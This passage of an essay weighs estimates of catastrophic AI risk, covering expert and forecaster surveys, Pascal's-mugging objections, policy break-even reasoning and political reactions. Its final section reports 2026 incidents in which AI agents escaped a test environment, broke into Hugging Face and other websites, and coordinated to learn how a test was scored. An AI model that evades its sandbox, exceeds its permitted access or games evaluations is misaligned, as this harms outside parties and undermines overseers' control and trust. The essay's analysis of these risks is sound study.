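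Most of them thought smaller disasters were likely. The median expert gave a 62% probability that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%.

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. Assuming no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome, defined as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The institute's definition requires about 800 times as many deaths, so its much lower figures for 2030 don't contradict these.

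The 24 risks also overlap, so they don't form a partition, and their probabilities add up to more than 2. If AI helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, the harm could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

Researchers can give a catastrophe a substantial probability without worrying about it most. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named a threat to humanity's existence, while about 11% named malicious use. About 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks. This is good evidence that extinction does not dominate researchers' concerns, but someone who gives extinction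 a 5% probability could still worry more about fraud because it is already happening.

Researchers express more concern when asked about AI that improves itself. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading companies. The Romanian site Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long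 run.

All these results depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, an audience at Harvard University gave an average answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from the 2023 survey. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried about it than most.

Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers vary far less than those of human researchers, but the models were probably trained on many of the same texts, including reports of the surveys. Of their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, researchers, forecasters or other experts. Their answers should therefore add very little to confidence in the 10% figure.

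All of the medians are far above the 10⁻¹⁶ probability that Pascal, in Bostrom's story, gives to the mugger keeping his promise. A few forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave tiny probabilities. They may be right, but a critic who agrees with them has to explain why most specialists are wrong by a factor of thousands. The failure of earlier doomsday predictions doesn't sufficiently explain this, since most of them came from very different methods.

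### What shorter timelines change

The institute's figures depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes forecasts of when AI will reach particular abilities. One milestone is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group reported that its forecast dates had moved slightly earlier again.

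The group made a much larger change in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the forecasters involved now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

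These forecasts affect how much weight each column of the table deserves, although they predict ability rather than catastrophe. Suppose slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities. Someone who gives rapid progress a probability of 20% would put the risk by 2100 at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. Raising the 20% to 60% gives 6.8%. Tripling the probability of rapid progress therefore less than doubles the risk, because the experts also saw some danger if progress is slow.

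### Can one person make a difference?

A high probability of catastrophe does not show that anyone can prevent it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley made this point in April 2026, in reply to the claim that work on AI safety can't be a Pascal's mugging because the risk is high. Thornley imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying. He replies that this can't be a mugging because hell has a probability of 50%, but that probability doesn't make it any more likely that he can control the coin.

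The relevant probability is the tiny chance that handing over the wallet changes the result, not the 50%. Thornley concludes that whether something is a mugging depends on the chance of making a difference rather than the size of the danger. A defender of AI safety work therefore has to show that it is likely enough to make one.

Thornley thinks an individual can affect the outcome, because it is still unsettled and almost anyone can influence a president or the head of an AI company through a chain of about four steps. But even a short chain may transmit very little influence. If each person passes on a tenth of the influence, one ten-thousandth remains after four steps, and if each passes on a hundredth, one part in 100 million remains.

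A better way to estimate one person's effect is to start with what a large group could achieve. Suppose the risk is 5%, and 10,000 people would lower it to 4.5% by spending their careers on it. Each person then lowers the risk by an average of 0.5 percentage points ÷ 10,000, or 1 in 2 million. If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, each career saves 400 lives on average. The half-point reduction is open to dispute, but people make similar assumptions about medical research and political campaigns, where one person also rarely decides the result.

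This calculation counts only the benefits of safety work. Some of that work might increase the risk, for instance by helping companies build more powerful systems sooner. If 60% of the effort lowers the risk and 40% raises it by a similar amount, the net benefit is a fifth of what it would be if all of it helped. If nobody can tell which effect is larger, the expected benefit could be zero. This is a serious objection to particular projects, but it doesn't depend on the probabilities being small.

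Thornley's argument also applies less to governments than to individuals. The United States government can require tests, fund research or restrict the release of a model. If the danger is real and can be reduced, a large government's chance of reducing it is not tiny. Someone could therefore reasonably refuse to change careers to work on AI risk and still support public spending on it.

Even a very small chance of making a difference can be worth acting on. Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, notes that people routinely guard against risks of about one in a million. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and Lewis puts the chance of a fatal crash from engine failure at less than one in a million flights. Airliners can nevertheless land on one engine, and pilots practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. A pilot who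 skipped the training would probably never cause an accident, yet nobody thinks the pilots who attend are victims of Pascal's mugging.

Lewis gives similar figures for engineers, who have reduced building collapses to perhaps one per million buildings a year. An asteroid large enough to threaten humanity is rarer still, with a probability between one in a million and one in 10 million per century. With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000 expected deaths a century, which is enough to justify some telescopes to look for asteroids.

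Lewis accepts that different rules may be appropriate for a probability like 10⁻⁶⁰, and that some ordinary precautions may not be worth taking. The reason to drop those precautions would be that their costs exceed their benefits, not that a one-in-a-million risk is too small to consider. The probability of a risk depends on how people divide it, so Lewis suggests treating a risk as ordinary if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable division.

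The comparison with pilot training shows that a small chance of success is no reason to stop work on AI safety, but it doesn't show that the work succeeds. Airlines have records of engine failures that pilots survived because of their training, while nobody has a similar record of AI catastrophes that safety researchers prevented. Both the danger and the benefit of the work are therefore matters of judgement.

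### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

People in the AI industry call a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) described growing public interest in these estimates in September 2026, after researchers at the AI company Anthropic issued a warning. The company's head of alignment science, who studies how to make AI do what people intend, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. The International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reported that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said 10% did not seem unreasonable. Hinton also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

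Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the Anthropic figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Shendruk also restates it as a risk by 2030, although the original statement was about the next ten years. In a way, this mistake supports the objection, because it shows how easily such a figure loses its meaning as people repeat it.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, made the most developed version of this objection. They considered three ways to support a forecast:

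- **Past cases.** Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of similar houses. Extinction caused by AI has no suitable reference class.
- **Theory.** Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from the laws of motion. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and society will develop.
- **Judgement.** Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only state a personal opinion, and putting a number on it doesn't make it more reliable.

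Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's opinion is not such a reason. Governments must also choose which of many speculative dangers to address, and they give little attention to some, such as alien invasion.

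*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends stated probabilities because they make forecasters accountable by letting others check who predicts AI progress well. This is a good reason to collect forecasts about the next few years. The argument is weaker for extinction, because forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament did not correlate with their beliefs about threats to humanity's existence.

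Surveys may also fail to measure anything stable. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that the 2023 survey treated AI researchers as though they had special knowledge of the future. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that people underestimate how robust its methods are because of misunderstandings. But even a perfect sample would show only what researchers believe, and beliefs about very small risks can be unstable. The public's median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million after a change in the question.

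However, unreliable numbers are not a reason to assume that the risk is low. A policy of doing nothing relies on a very low estimate, such as 0.001%, which is no easier to justify than 10%. Nor does the uncertainty justify claiming a 1% risk only because nobody can rule it out, a move Thorstad calls the nontrivial probability gambit.

The unreliability matters more for some policies than for others. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 800 million people and a government values preventing each death at $1 million, making the loss $800 trillion. The table compares two imaginary policies.

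| Policy | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth its cost if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and incident reports | $10 billion | 1% | 0.125% |
| A long halt to AI development | $10 trillion | 50% | 2.5% |

For the halt, the break-even probability is $10 trillion ÷ (0.5 × $800 trillion) = 2.5%. The experts' median forecasts for 2100 were 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Testing would be worth its cost at either figure, so a government could adopt it without deciding which forecast to trust. But the halt would be worth its cost only at the higher figure, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger against the halt than against testing.

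They have not used the objection to dismiss AI as unimportant. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this leads to superintelligence. They also call society's resilience to shocks the most neglected defence against AI risks. This fits their earlier argument, because better protection against cyberattacks or epidemics is useful whatever the probability of extinction.

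### Big bang, low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that people who dismiss catastrophic AI risk need better evidence than people who want to investigate it. The paper responds to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already doing harm. The editorial called warnings of extinction "fearmongering narratives" and suggested they helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

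Price's principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Institutions already guard more against one kind of error when it does more harm than the other. A hospital's emergency department accepts many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible, and a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. For AI, wrongly ignoring a real danger could lead to billions of deaths. Price thinks *Nature* could not have drawn on enough expertise to rule that out.

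Price's main comparison is with the Space Shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned months before the launch that rubber seals in the rockets could fail. The night before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. Price concludes that an unwelcome warning from experts is no reason to doubt their expertise.

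Price admits that the Challenger and AI cases differ. Thiokol's engineers had designed the part that failed, and NASA had an official process for hearing their concerns. AI researchers are warning about systems that don't exist yet, and leading researchers disagree with one another. The comparison is therefore a stronger reason to listen to the warning than to believe it.

A more basic objection is that the acceptable risk could shrink without limit as the possible death toll grows. NASA's managers claimed a risk of 1 in 100,000 for a crew of seven. Allowing the same number of expected deaths for 8 billion people would require a risk of about 1 in 100 trillion. If we also count 10¹⁶ people who might live in the future, the limit falls to roughly 1 in 10²⁰. No safety argument is reliable enough to support such a figure, so anyone could block any project by describing a large enough disaster.

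Price replies that the people raising the alarm must have relevant expertise, and that the probabilities they claim for AI are very far from tiny. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper bound on acceptable risk. Even the experts' estimate of 0.08% for 2030 is 8,000 times that rate.

This is a good answer for AI, but it makes the principle less important, because a 2% or 10% chance of 800 million deaths would deserve attention under any ordinary standard. The answer also depends on the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. Price responds that the Challenger engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that decision makers often have to use rough judgements because doing nothing is also a choice.

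The principle is most convincing as a rule about what to investigate, because research takes few resources compared with the possible loss. It can't settle whether to halt AI development, because a halt might delay new medicines or protection against other disasters, and someone who feared those losses could argue for an equally low threshold for the risks of stopping.

### From "purely hypothetical" to "guardrails"

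Views like *Nature*'s appeared in other publications in 2023. Price quotes a *Washington Post* article that described extinction from AI as "a purely hypothetical risk" derived from thought experiments. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics said that attention to speculative dangers was distracting people from discrimination and threats to privacy and labour rights. Present harms deserve attention, but they are not evidence about how likely a later catastrophe is.

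President Donald Trump made the most prominent dismissal of 2026 on 14 September, when he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

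The change of tone is evidence about politics, not about the risk. It also shows that a person can stop calling a danger imaginary and still hold the same view on regulation. Worry about China is an argument about the downsides of acting, and it would have some force even if the danger were large.

The American public was more worried than the president. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports a late September survey in which 80% of respondents called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control.

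### Misbehaviour and catastrophe

By then there were incidents to observe. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August METR, an independent evaluator, found that hundreds of agents had worked together in the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Pointer mentions several other incidents in which agents from large companies broke into the websites of businesses, research institutions and government agencies.

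One part of the danger is no longer purely hypothetical. In these incidents, AI systems evaded restrictions that their developers had set and harmed outsiders without anyone telling them to.

For a catastrophe to happen, the systems would also have to be able to do enormous damage, people would have to fail to stop them in time, and the harm would have to spread across the world. Breaking into a website to cheat on a test is evidence about how well developers control their systems, but little evidence about whether such systems could kill hundreds of millions of people.

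Bayes' rule shows how much the incidents should change someone's mind. Suppose a person puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%. She thinks incidents like those of 2026 had a 90% probability if AI is going to cause a catastrophe and a 60% probability if it isn't, since new technology often goes wrong in its early years. Her new probability is:

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.045 ÷ 0.615 ≈ 7.3%

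If she had thought such incidents were only 10% likely in a world without a catastrophe, the result would be about 32%. People who had been confident that AI systems would not behave like this should therefore change their minds much more than people who had always expected misbehaviour, whether or not it led to disaster.

Some of the institute's forecasters had expected smaller disasters to lead to protective measures in time, and the response to the incidents gives their view some support. According to Pointer, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model in September over safety concerns, and major AI companies signed an agreement with the White House that calls for internal and external reviews. However, the agreement was voluntary, and Congress was not expected to pass any of the proposed laws soon.
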